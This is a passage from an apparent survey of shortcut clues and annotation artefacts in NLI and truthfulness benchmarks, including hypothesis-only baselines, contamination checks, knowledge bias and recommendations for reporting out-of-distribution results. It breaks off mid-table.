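| Data | Overlapping pairs, entailed | Overlapping pairs, neutral | Overlapping pairs, contradiction | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2,139 | 69 | 172 | 90% |
| Synthetic | 24,360 | 690 | 1,504 | 92% |

Full overlap is more than twice as common in the synthetic data, at 3.9 per cent of entailed pairs against 1.6, but it predicts entailment hardly any better. The generator had trained on MNLI and reproduced its proportions, whereas Llama and the other models in Proebsting and Poliak's study had only a prompt and produced patterns of their own. HANS also tests overlap, so a model could learn that "swimming" means contradiction without scoring lower on it. The result is reassuring about one shortcut, in data from a generator tuned to imitate a human dataset, but it doesn't test the hypothesis clues.

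### Does a low premise-free score mean clean data?

*SEA-NLI*, which tests knowledge of eight Southeast Asian cultures, was built with more precautions against these problems than most datasets. One example requires knowing that a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall is a kind of durian, not bedding. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under a list of rules. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words, contradictions could not rely on a plain "not", and neutral hypotheses could not use words such as "might". A pilot showed that some frequent words still predicted labels, so those were banned too.

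The team then trained a bag-of-words classifier on the English pairs and rejected any pair that either it or DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model, labelled correctly. Only 492 of 23,712 pairs (2.07 per cent) passed. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs, and the team repeated the process for four rounds in all. 27 native speakers then checked the results and changed 8.89 per cent of the labels. The finished dataset has a *normal* set of 1,443 pairs from the first round and a *hard* set of 717 rewritten pairs.

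Judging by the sizes, the filter seems to have done less for the normal set than this description implies. The set keeps three hypotheses for each premise, so its 1,443 pairs cover 481 premises, just under the 492 pairs that passed the filter. Most likely, when one pair passed, the other two with the same premise were kept as well, in which case most of the normal set never passed the filter.

The team checked for shortcuts in three ways. Two are rules that rank hypotheses by overlap with the premise or by length, then label the highest as entailment, the middle as contradiction and the lowest as neutral. The third is the test in which two prompted Gemma models saw only the hypotheses. All scores are F1 on the English text, but the Gemma range also covers the regional languages.

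| Check | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap rule | 57% | 54% | 40% |
| Hypothesis length rule | 51% | 39% | 54% |
| Prompted Gemma models, hypothesis only | not given | 21–24% | 23–29% |

The team relies on the low scores in the last row. But the length rule doesn't use the premise either, and it scored 54 per cent on the hard set, about twice Gemma's score. So the hypotheses carried information about the labels, and the prompted models failed to use it. The team attributes the 54 per cent to a surplus of entailed pairs. If that is right, 33.3 per cent is the wrong baseline for the hard set, because a classifier that had learned how common each label is would beat it without reading anything.

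Gemma never trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so it could not have learned their clues. A classifier trained on them would probably do worse than it did on Proebsting and Poliak's data, because of the rules and the filter, but its result might well differ from Gemma's. The filter could cause the problem that Gururangan and colleagues described. If "market" predicted entailment before filtering, the filter will have removed the entailed pairs containing it, because the bag-of-words classifier got them right, and the remaining pairs with that word will tend to have other labels. Selection against DeBERTa has had a visible effect too. A multilingual relative of DeBERTa scored 69 per cent on the normal English set and 44 on the hard one, while GPT-5.4 fell from 89 to 78.

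Two experiments would test the question better than prompting. The first is to train and test a classifier on the finished hypotheses with ten-fold cross-validation, although with about 1,900 training examples a low score would prove little. The second is to train a classifier on the hypotheses of the unfiltered pairs and test it on the finished ones. In that experiment, a score above the majority rate would mean that the original clues had survived, and a score well below chance would mean that the filter had reversed them.

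## Do current large language models still use these clues?

BERT, RoBERTa and similar networks learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction when researchers *fine-tuned* them (trained them further) on SNLI or MNLI. People usually skip this step with large language models and instead put the two sentences and a question into a prompt. Nearly all the studies that found models relying on hypothesis clues used fine-tuned models, most of them small, so their results may not apply to a large model that has not been trained on the dataset.

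A prompted model could still have other ways to answer without comparing the two sentences. SNLI and MNLI have been online for years, so the model's general training may have included the test pairs and their answers. The model may also rely on facts from that training to label the hypothesis as true or false. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes bias towards known facts to general training, and hypothesis-only bias to training on a dataset with artefacts.

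### Scores on the standard tests

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six *base* models from the Llama and Mistral families, which have general language training but no training to follow instructions. Without worked examples in the prompt, all six did poorly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. Adding one example improved the scores sharply, but using more than ten helped little further. With examples, the best models reached 80 to 90 per cent on some datasets, but none passed 70 per cent on ANLI's third and hardest round.

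Newer models do well without examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report that OLMo 3 7B, also a base model, scored 88.8 per cent on MNLI with none, a point above a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are about the same size, reached only about 67 per cent in Madaan's tests, according to Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*

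Models have probably passed the 70 per cent ceiling on ANLI too. Averaged over all three rounds, GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2 and Grok 4.7 77.9. But these averages include the easier rounds, and OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0 per cent on the first round and only 56.8 on the third. They therefore don't quite prove that a model has passed 70 per cent on the test that Madaan and colleagues used.

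Scores from prompts without examples also depend on the prompt's details. On MNLI's matched development set, GPT-4o scored 81.5 per cent in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study but 91 per cent in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025).

Min, Yang and Wein also tested GPT-4o on HANS, where it scored 82 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for a BERT model they fine-tuned on MNLI. In McCoy and colleagues' study, crowd workers averaged 76 per cent on HANS and linguists 97. When Min, Yang and Wein added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87 per cent on HANS but fell from 91 to 75 on MNLI. The gain on HANS came from GPT-4o rejecting more hypotheses when given the diagrams, not from comparing the sentences better.

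Larger models seem to resist the lexical overlap heuristic in Japanese as well. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested models on sentence pairs with words such as *shika* (roughly "only"). Smaller models often failed when the two sentences looked alike but the premise didn't entail the hypothesis, while larger ones generally got these pairs right.

The best models may have little room left to improve on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong, and in every one the correct label was open to some interpretation. For one pair, most of the 100 people who relabelled it chose the model's answer rather than the gold label.

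### Have the models already seen the test?

To check for contamination, Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models from scratch, so they knew exactly what text the models had trained on. They measured how much of each test example consisted of eight-token runs that also appeared in that text (tokens are words or pieces of words). They compared scores on the full test with scores on the examples that had little overlap. Much of SNLI and MNLI overlapped with the training text, probably because the premises come from public sources, but this had almost no effect on the scores.

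Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a version of OLMo's training text for matching runs of 13 words. They found matches for 72 per cent of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21 per cent of MNLI's. They found matches for only 1 to 4 per cent of long hypotheses, so the text includes many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI but few of the test items themselves.

They also tested whether a model does better on a damaged sentence pair if its training text included the premise. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation of the models' scores, but the search for premises in the training text misses paraphrased or reformatted copies. Outside researchers also cannot search the training text of models such as GPT-4o.

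### What models do when words are missing

Fine-tuned and prompted models behave differently when the premise carries no information. When Ignatev and colleagues gave such premises to a fine-tuned RoBERTa, it still answered from the hypothesis and scored below chance on Hard examples. GPT-4o, which judged the hypotheses against uninformative pictures, stayed close to chance on Hard examples. The only pattern the team found in its answers was that it tended to choose "neutral" when a hypothesis mentioned a thought or intention, as in "Boys trying to escape an incoming storm". This is reasonable because a picture can hardly show an intention.

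Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged both sentences instead. With its nouns deleted, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a". People find many such pairs hard or impossible to label. To compare models of different ability, they calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

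Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance accuracy, which is one third for three labels. A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent keeps about 65 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. The table gives accuracy on intact pairs, then $R$ for pairs without nouns and for pairs without the premise. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| Model | MNLI, intact | ANLI, intact | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, no premise | ANLI, no premise |
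|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72 | 24 | not given | not given |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70 | 19 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68 | 14 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63 | 29 | 27 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49 | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47 | 25 | 17 | 32 |
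| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36 | 23 | not given | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43 | 38 | not given | not given |

With nouns removed from the text, every model kept more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI, a dataset designed to discourage such clues. The gap was small only for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. Its figures come from the first 400 items of each task. The fine-tuned RoBERTa and the prompted models show the same pattern, which suggests that the datasets cause it.

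Models also tend to repeat one answer when the input makes little sense. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 per cent of MNLI pairs. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all pairs from its score on each pair, then chose the answer with the highest result. This raised DeepSeek's $R$ from 22 to 49.

The premise-free results are the closest equivalent to the hypothesis-only tests of 2018. OLMo 3 32B's $R$ of 39 on MNLI corresponds to an accuracy of about 55 per cent. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 54.3, so the prompted model did about as well without that training. OLMo may have learned how people write NLI hypotheses from examples on the web, or its answers may just reflect how plausible each hypothesis is. On ANLI, GPT-4o scored roughly 47 per cent without the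 premise, compared with 42 to 43 per cent for the trained classifier. Many ANLI hypotheses are about facts from Wikipedia, so GPT-4o may simply have identified the true ones using facts from its training data.

If the clues keep accuracy up, deleting the words that carry them should remove the advantage on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. In MNLI these words are often function words such as "not" and "never". When the researchers deleted the nouns, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on those pairs than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, it fell more on those pairs. Both OLMo models and Qwen3.8 showed this reversal on MNLI, but the other models did not show it consistently.

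To rule out memorisation, the team built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or with instructions to avoid its best-known clues. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the team kept only those whose labels matched the intended ones.

| | MNLI style (168 pairs) | Clues avoided (148 pairs) |
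|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Large language models, intact pairs | 98.2–100% | 93.2–98.0% |
| $R$ without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| $R$ with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Each of the eight large models kept more of its performance without nouns on the MNLI-style pairs, and the order reversed for all seven that the team tested with only nouns and verbs. So current large models, including a reasoning model, can use hypothesis clues on text they have never seen.

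But these results are for damaged input. On intact pairs, each model scored between 0.8 and 5.0 points lower when the pairs avoided the clues, and some of that drop may come from other differences, such as the longer hypotheses. The gap on MNLI is also much smaller than it used to be. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6 per cent on the intact pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 87.4 on the rest, while DIIN, a fine-tuned network, scored 87.6 and 64.1 on a similar split in 2018. OLMo still makes about twice as many errors on the harder pairs, but ambiguous labels could account for some of them.

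### Judging a hypothesis by whether it is true

A model can also answer without the premise by using knowledge of the subject from its training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. With all the evidence removed, models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the questions contained no useful give-away words and the models were often relying on prior knowledge.

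Models use this knowledge as a shortcut in NLI. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this *attestation bias*. A model is more likely to answer "entailment" if its training text has led it to classify the hypothesis as true. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The paper replaces the premise with "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail the hypothesis, although the hypothesis is still true.

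Researchers first asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, then tested it on the hypotheses paired with random premises. Answering "entailment" to these pairs was counted as an error, and LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to do so when they had called the hypothesis true. A manual check found that 9.6 per cent of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

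The bias had a large effect on ordinary pairs. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that relies on its knowledge will get this right. With the sentences swapped, the hypothesis is still true but no longer follows, because a company can own something without having bought it. The scores below are on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Knowledge points to the correct label | Knowledge points to the wrong label |
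|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 |

The names in a sentence seem to trigger the models' memory. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 per cent of the entailments with their original names but only 55.3 per cent with random well-known names in their place, although the swap did not change the inference. Telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference.

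Those three models date from 2022 and 2023. A newer study, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), used syllogisms, whose conclusions can be believable but invalid. For example, "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water" do not together imply that roses are flowers. The study compared accuracy when logic and belief agree with accuracy when they conflict.

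| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse when logic and belief conflicted, but the best ones dropped by only about a point. Size doesn't explain the variation, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning before answering may help, though it didn't prevent the drop in Qwen3-Next. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, found a significant bias towards prior beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

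Large models don't always ignore the premise. *JustLogic* (2025) swapped the paragraphs among 1,050 deduction problems, so that "Uncertain" became the right answer to all of them, and GPT-4o-mini gave that answer every time. The original problems do contain a clue, because a rule based only on the question can separate the "Uncertain" items from the rest with 84.6 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o-mini had not been trained on the problems, so it had no chance to learn this clue.

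McKenna and colleagues found a related bias towards "entailment" when the hypothesis's verb is more common than the premise's. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, explain why this bias often leads to the right answer. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific claim entails a general one, as "whisper" entails "talk". SNLI's crowd workers produced the same pattern when they wrote entailed hypotheses that were vaguer than the captions.

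Fine-tuning can strengthen a model's reliance on word frequency. Llama 3 8B scored 74.0 on pairs where relying on word frequency gives the right label and 61.7 where it gives the wrong one. After training on an NLI dataset in which entailed hypotheses had much more frequent verbs than their premises, it scored 85.2 and 62.5, so nearly all the improvement came on pairs where the shortcut works. The dataset was an extreme case, since the verbs in MNLI's entailed hypotheses are only slightly more frequent than those in their premises.

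### Emoji, filler words and "not"

Another way to test whether a model reacts to wording alone is to add a word that doesn't change the meaning. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) added filler such as "no cap", "tbh" or "deadass" to the end of each hypothesis. In separate tests, he replaced formal words with slang, and common nouns and verbs with emoji. The table shows accuracy on SNLI.

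| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.9% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% |

The filler result is the most relevant to hypothesis clues. ELECTRA called 14 per cent of entailed pairs contradictions when the hypothesis ended in filler, compared with 4 per cent in the emoji test. For example, it labelled "boys play football deadass" a contradiction of a premise describing two boys playing football. Adding slang, emoji and filler to some of its training examples brought its accuracy on the filler test back to 89.4 per cent. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1.6 points on SNLI and 0.7 on MNLI when filler was added. However, none of the filler expressions appears in SNLI or MNLI, so the test shows how models treat unfamiliar words but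 does not show whether they follow give-away words.

The emoji losses have a different cause. ELECTRA's vocabulary contains no emoji, so the program replaces each one with a marker for an unknown word. Emoji also lose some meaning, because one symbol can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy". This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini lost 4.9 points.

"Not" is among the strongest clues to contradiction in NLI data, but language models can also give it too little weight. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on completing sentences by choosing between a right and a wrong answer. The models chose correctly for 92 to 97 per cent of the positive sentences but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones, about the same as guessing. One typical error was choosing "bird" as an animal that cannot fly.

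Adding the negation still shifted the models' preference towards the right answer in at least 95 per cent of cases, though often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to late layers, where some components promote words associated with the subject whether or not the sentence contains "not". Preventing those layers from drawing on earlier words raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64 and 69 per cent. The tests used sentence completions, not NLI pairs, so they don't show whether the same models associate "not" with contradiction.

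## What should a test on unfamiliar data look like?

Hosseini and colleagues wanted NLI models that work on any kind of text. They trained the same models on four NLI datasets, one of them written by language models, then tested each model on all four and on eleven datasets from other tasks. Their results are a useful example because one model's accuracy varies by 37 points depending on the test set, and there are several possible explanations.

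### How they built GNLI

To build the synthetic dataset GNLI (General NLI), the researchers first generated premises. They gave FLAN-PaLM 2 L, a Google language model, 18 sample texts from eight domains, such as news, film reviews and Reddit posts, and it produced names of new domains with matching texts. The output was skewed towards certain kinds of web forum, so the team read about 1,000 samples, chose 38 domains by hand, and generated a balanced number of short texts (21 words on average) and paragraphs (60 words) across them.

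A larger model, FLAN-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, then generated a hypothesis and a label for each premise. The team had adapted it to MNLI by *prompt-tuning*, which trains only some extra input vectors, 100 in this case, without changing the model's weights. When they fine-tuned a much smaller model for the same task, it often copied part of the premise to make an entailment or inserted a negation to make a contradiction, which are two of the best-known artefacts in MNLI.

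Three of the researchers labelled the same 500 pairs. At least two agreed on 490 of them, and the generated label matched the majority label on 80.4 per cent of those. All three agreed on only 344, where the match was 89.5 per cent. In one disputed pair, a forum poster promises a video of the solution once a phone finishes resetting, and the hypothesis is that the poster has already solved the problem.

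Unfortunately, the paper's main experiments include no hypothesis-only score for GNLI. A generator tuned on MNLI may well reproduce MNLI's clues, much as Zhang and Pavlick's generator reproduced MNLI's link between full overlap and entailment.

### Reading the train-test table

The table gives accuracy for T5 XXL, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters. The last column covers the 490 GNLI pairs with human labels.

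| Trained on | Tested on MNLI | ANLI | WANLI | GNLI, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (392,000 pairs) | 92.1% | 55.4% | 65.9% | 83.3% |
| ANLI (162,000) | 90.0% | 73.4% | 67.0% | 82.9% |
| WANLI (102,000) | 84.6% | 60.0% | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| GNLI (671,000) | 91.8% | 57.9% | 65.4% | 82.7% |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that each test set's style and properties are still specific to its dataset, so training on the same type of data works best. But the MNLI model's fall from 92.1 to 55.4 per cent mixes poor transfer with the difficulty of ANLI. Comparing models within one column keeps the test set fixed. If $a_{S\to T}$ is the accuracy of a model trained on $S$ and tested on $T$, the fall splits into two parts:

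$$a_{M\to M} - a_{M\to A} = (a_{M\to M} - a_{A\to A}) + (a_{A\to A} - a_{M\to A})$$

Here $M$ is MNLI and $A$ is ANLI. The same sum works for WANLI.

| Test set | MNLI model's fall | Part that remains after training on the test set's own source | Part that such training recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 36.7 points | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| WANLI | 26.2 points | 5.7 | 20.5 |

About half of the drop in accuracy on ANLI has little to do with where the training data came from. ANLI's writers tried to make models fail, and even a model trained on their examples gets more than a quarter of the test wrong.

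The split is approximate. ANLI has fewer than half as many training pairs as MNLI, so more training data might raise the 73.4 per cent score. A model trained on ANLI also learns ANLI's own clues, which inflates the scores in the last column without making the model better at comparing sentences. The WANLI figures also depend on the model. T5-large, with 770 million parameters, scored 92.1 per cent on WANLI after training on it, nearly six points more than the far larger XXL. By that score, WANLI is no harder than MNLI, and the whole fall in accuracy comes from poor transfer.

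Transfer is also lopsided. The ANLI model loses only two points on MNLI, while the MNLI model trails by 18 on ANLI. If the only cause were the difference in style between the datasets, I would expect transfer to suffer in both directions. It does with T5-small, whose ANLI model is 13 points behind on MNLI, so a large model seems able to cope with the change of style but not with the harder pairs.

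### Testing on other tasks

TRUE is a benchmark of factual consistency. Each example pairs a source with a text that may or may not agree with it. Five of its eleven datasets contain summaries, three contain dialogue, two contain fact-checking claims and one contains paraphrases. Models are scored by area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Random guessing gives 50%. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold used to separate consistent from inconsistent texts, which makes it less sensitive than accuracy to differences in label balance.

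| Trained on | T5-small (60 million parameters) | T5-large | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MNLI, ANLI and WANLI together | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Training on GNLI instead of MNLI improved results by 8.6 points for the smallest model and 3.0 for the largest. A sample of 392,000 GNLI pairs did about as well as the full dataset, so its size doesn't explain the gain. For XXL, a mixture of the three older datasets worked just as well as GNLI. TrueTeacher, a synthetic dataset made for checking consistency, gave better results than GNLI or the mixture, at 88.1.

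GNLI's advantage on TRUE is much smaller on the other NLI datasets. The XXL model trained on GNLI scores within half a point of the MNLI model on MNLI and WANLI, and 2.4 points higher on ANLI. I would expect this if GNLI's hypotheses are written like MNLI's but its premises are more varied. TRUE includes long sources such as news articles, whereas MNLI's premises are mostly single sentences. GNLI probably helps on TRUE because it covers a wider range of domains and lengths, not because its hypotheses contain fewer artefacts.

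### Is style to blame?

Hosseini and colleagues call the effect of stylistic variation on generalisation "well-known", citing Belinkov's team and Adila and Kang. But earlier in the same paper, they cite Adila and Kang for the more accurate claim that how NLI datasets generalise to new settings is "less explored".

The study by Belinkov and colleagues supports the claim that the clues in SNLI's hypotheses mostly fail on other datasets, so a model that relies on them should lose accuracy there. It doesn't show how much of the loss the clues cause, because the team's attempts to remove them gave small or doubtful gains and the twelve test sets differ from SNLI in many other ways.

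Adila and Kang instead studied overlap, using one random seed, and presented their result as preliminary. They also list their choice of data as a limitation, because some examples meant to be unfamiliar may fall within the range of the training data. Hosseini and colleagues cite both papers when discussing genre and topic, but neither paper varies genre or topic while keeping everything else fixed.

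Difficulty is a strong rival explanation for a drop in score on unfamiliar data. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated difficulty by testing people. They collected 15 unfamiliar test sets for eight language tasks, including NLI, and used no data from them in training. Annotators read instructions and a few examples from the familiar dataset, then labelled 1,000 examples from each unfamiliar one. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on the familiar tests and 74.6 on the unfamiliar ones, where people averaged 81.3. If people would also have averaged 89.2 on the familiar tests, their score would have dropped by 7.9 points, about half as much as ELECTRA's. They left out WNLI, Adila and Kang's main test set, for lack of suitable data.

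Some of the human errors are disagreements over labelling rules, because the annotators had learned the rules from another dataset. A change in labelling rules can lower a good model's score by many points. SICK labels some pairs neutral that SNLI would label contradictions, because SNLI assumes both sentences describe the same photo. The proportion of each label can also change. A model trained on MNLI has learned from data in which about a third of the pairs are contradictions, but in WANLI only 15 per cent are.

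Genre may matter less than people assume. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* (2021) distinguishes *background shift*, a change in features such as topic that don't depend on the label, from *semantic shift*, a change in features that do. It treats moves between SNLI, MNLI and RTE as mainly background shifts. Under its definition, however, a give-away word such as "nobody" is a semantic feature because it goes with one label, so a move from SNLI to RTE involves both kinds of shift.

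The GNLI pairs with human labels come closer to testing a change of genre alone, because a model tuned on MNLI wrote the hypotheses. The XXL model trained on MNLI scored 83.3 per cent on these pairs, and the one trained on GNLI scored 82.7. With 490 pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the many new domains reduced the MNLI model's accuracy little or not at all.

### Four kinds of test

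Researchers have four main ways to find out whether a model depends on artefacts, and each leaves different explanations open.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What else could lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dataset, such as WANLI for an MNLI model | Clues, genre, label rules and difficulty | Only the general task | Any of the other changes |
| Challenge set, such as HANS | Whether one known shortcut gives the right answer | The shortcut applies to every example | Rare grammar or odd sentences |
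| Subset without helpful clues, such as SNLI's Hard pairs | Whether the hypothesis's clues point to the label | Source, writers and label rules | Ambiguous pairs, or a different shortcut |
| Edited pairs | The premise and the correct label | The hypothesis and all its clues | Premises unlike the training text |

Testing on another dataset best approximates real use but is the least useful test for finding out why a model fails. If accuracy drops, a developer has reason not to trust the model on that kind of text, which may be all the developer needs to know, but the drop can't show that artefacts are responsible. A good score can't rule out that the model relies on artefacts, because the new dataset may contain the same clues.

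A challenge set is good for detecting a particular shortcut, because we can predict exactly which examples a model that relies on it will get wrong, as happened with BERT on HANS. But a challenge set covers only shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

The Hard subset keeps the most factors constant, but it needs a control for difficulty, such as Liu's retraining without the clue patterns. Edited pairs give the clearest evidence that a model uses the premise.

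If the four tests disagree, the pattern can help identify why a model fails. Suppose a model drops 20 points on WANLI but does equally well on Easy and Hard pairs and adjusts its answers correctly when the premise changes. Hypothesis clues would then be an unlikely cause, and I would look at label rules next. If the model also fails on Hard pairs and edited pairs, hypothesis clues become the most likely cause.

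### What to report

Seven pieces of information would let a reader judge most scores on unfamiliar data. None of them is expensive.

1. Give a hypothesis-only score for the training source and the test set, and name the classifier. In Elazar's comparison, the best hypothesis-only model reached 55.7 per cent on WANLI, so the XXL model's 65.9 after training on MNLI is only ten points better than ignoring the premise. Without that figure, 65.9 looks like a model that understands two thirds of the pairs.

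2. Give the majority rate. RoBERTa trained on RTE scored 75.1 per cent on RTE and 82.0 on SNLI in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, as if it did better on unfamiliar data. But the test merges neutral and contradiction, so always answering "not entailed" scores about 66 per cent on SNLI and only about half on RTE. The model's lead over that baseline fell from roughly 25 points to 16.

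3. Train a hypothesis-only model on the source and test it on the target. If it beats the majority rate there, relying on the source's clues can help, and a high score doesn't show that the full-input model has avoided them. Proebsting and Poliak's model trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88 per cent on GPT-4's, so GPT-4's pairs would be a poor place to test whether an SNLI model has stopped using clues. If it does worse than the majority rate, the clues may mislead. A reviewer pointed out to Belinkov's team that this check can miss the same habit expressed in different words. The team replied that pretrained word vectors, which place similar words close together, might reduce the problem.

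4. Don't choose settings on the target data. Belinkov and colleagues did, and several of their largest gains ended at the majority rate. Development data from the training source will do, and so will a third dataset. Anyone who does tune on the target should give the baseline model the same number of attempts.

5. Run several seeds and report the spread. The 100 BERT runs that looked alike on MNLI differed widely on HANS. Hosseini and colleagues give one figure per model in their main tables, so the 0.06 points between GNLI and the three-dataset mixture for XXL mean nothing. Their 8.6-point gain for the small model is more likely to hold.

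6. Break the results down by correct label, and report how often the model gives each answer. A shortcut usually raises accuracy on one label and lowers it on another, so the average can look like harmless guessing. The share of each answer also reveals a model that has collapsed onto the commonest label.

7. State how the model's labels map onto the target's. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, and the target has only "entailed" and "not entailed". Taking the top answer gives "entailed". Adding up the other two gives "not entailed", with 0.60. Belinkov and colleagues took the top answer and published the mapping for every dataset, while Hosseini's team avoided the choice by training separate two-label models for TRUE.

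### Truthfulness questions

The hypothesis-only test works on any benchmark in which the answer should depend on two pieces of text. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, applied it to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Without access to the question, their classifier used six features of the answer: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedges such as "probably", the number of words, the average word length and the proportion of distinct words. It picked out true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

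Most of that came from negation. A true answer to a question about a myth often denies something, so it makes sense that negation is linked to true answers, just as "not" is linked to contradiction in NLI. But using this link is not evidence that a model knows the facts.

The researchers ran the same six features on other benchmarks. The scores are AUC, on the same scale as for TRUE.

| Benchmark | Text the classifier saw | AUC |
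|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (made-up answers) | answer | 97.3 |
| MedHallu (made-up medical answers) | answer | 82.1 |
| TruthfulQA | answer | 71.5 |
| MNLI | hypothesis | 64.1 |
| SNLI | hypothesis | 59.1 |
| FEVER | claim | 57.8 |
| ANLI | hypothesis | 55.9 |
| RTE | hypothesis | 50.0 |

HaluEval's invented answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to tell them apart. The order of SNLI and MNLI suggests that weak classifiers can miss clues. In 2018, classifiers that could use every word found much stronger clues in SNLI than in MNLI, but SNLI's clues include words such as "sleeping" and "outdoors", which none of the six features can capture.

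Namjoo's team then deleted TruthfulQA pairs that reinforced the six features until the classifier could barely beat chance, leaving 476 pairs. To see whether the deletions mattered, they trained simple true-or-false classifiers on the internal vectors of nine language models and tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs. In these pairs the false answer had the negations, hedges and length that usually mark a true one.

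| Language model | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

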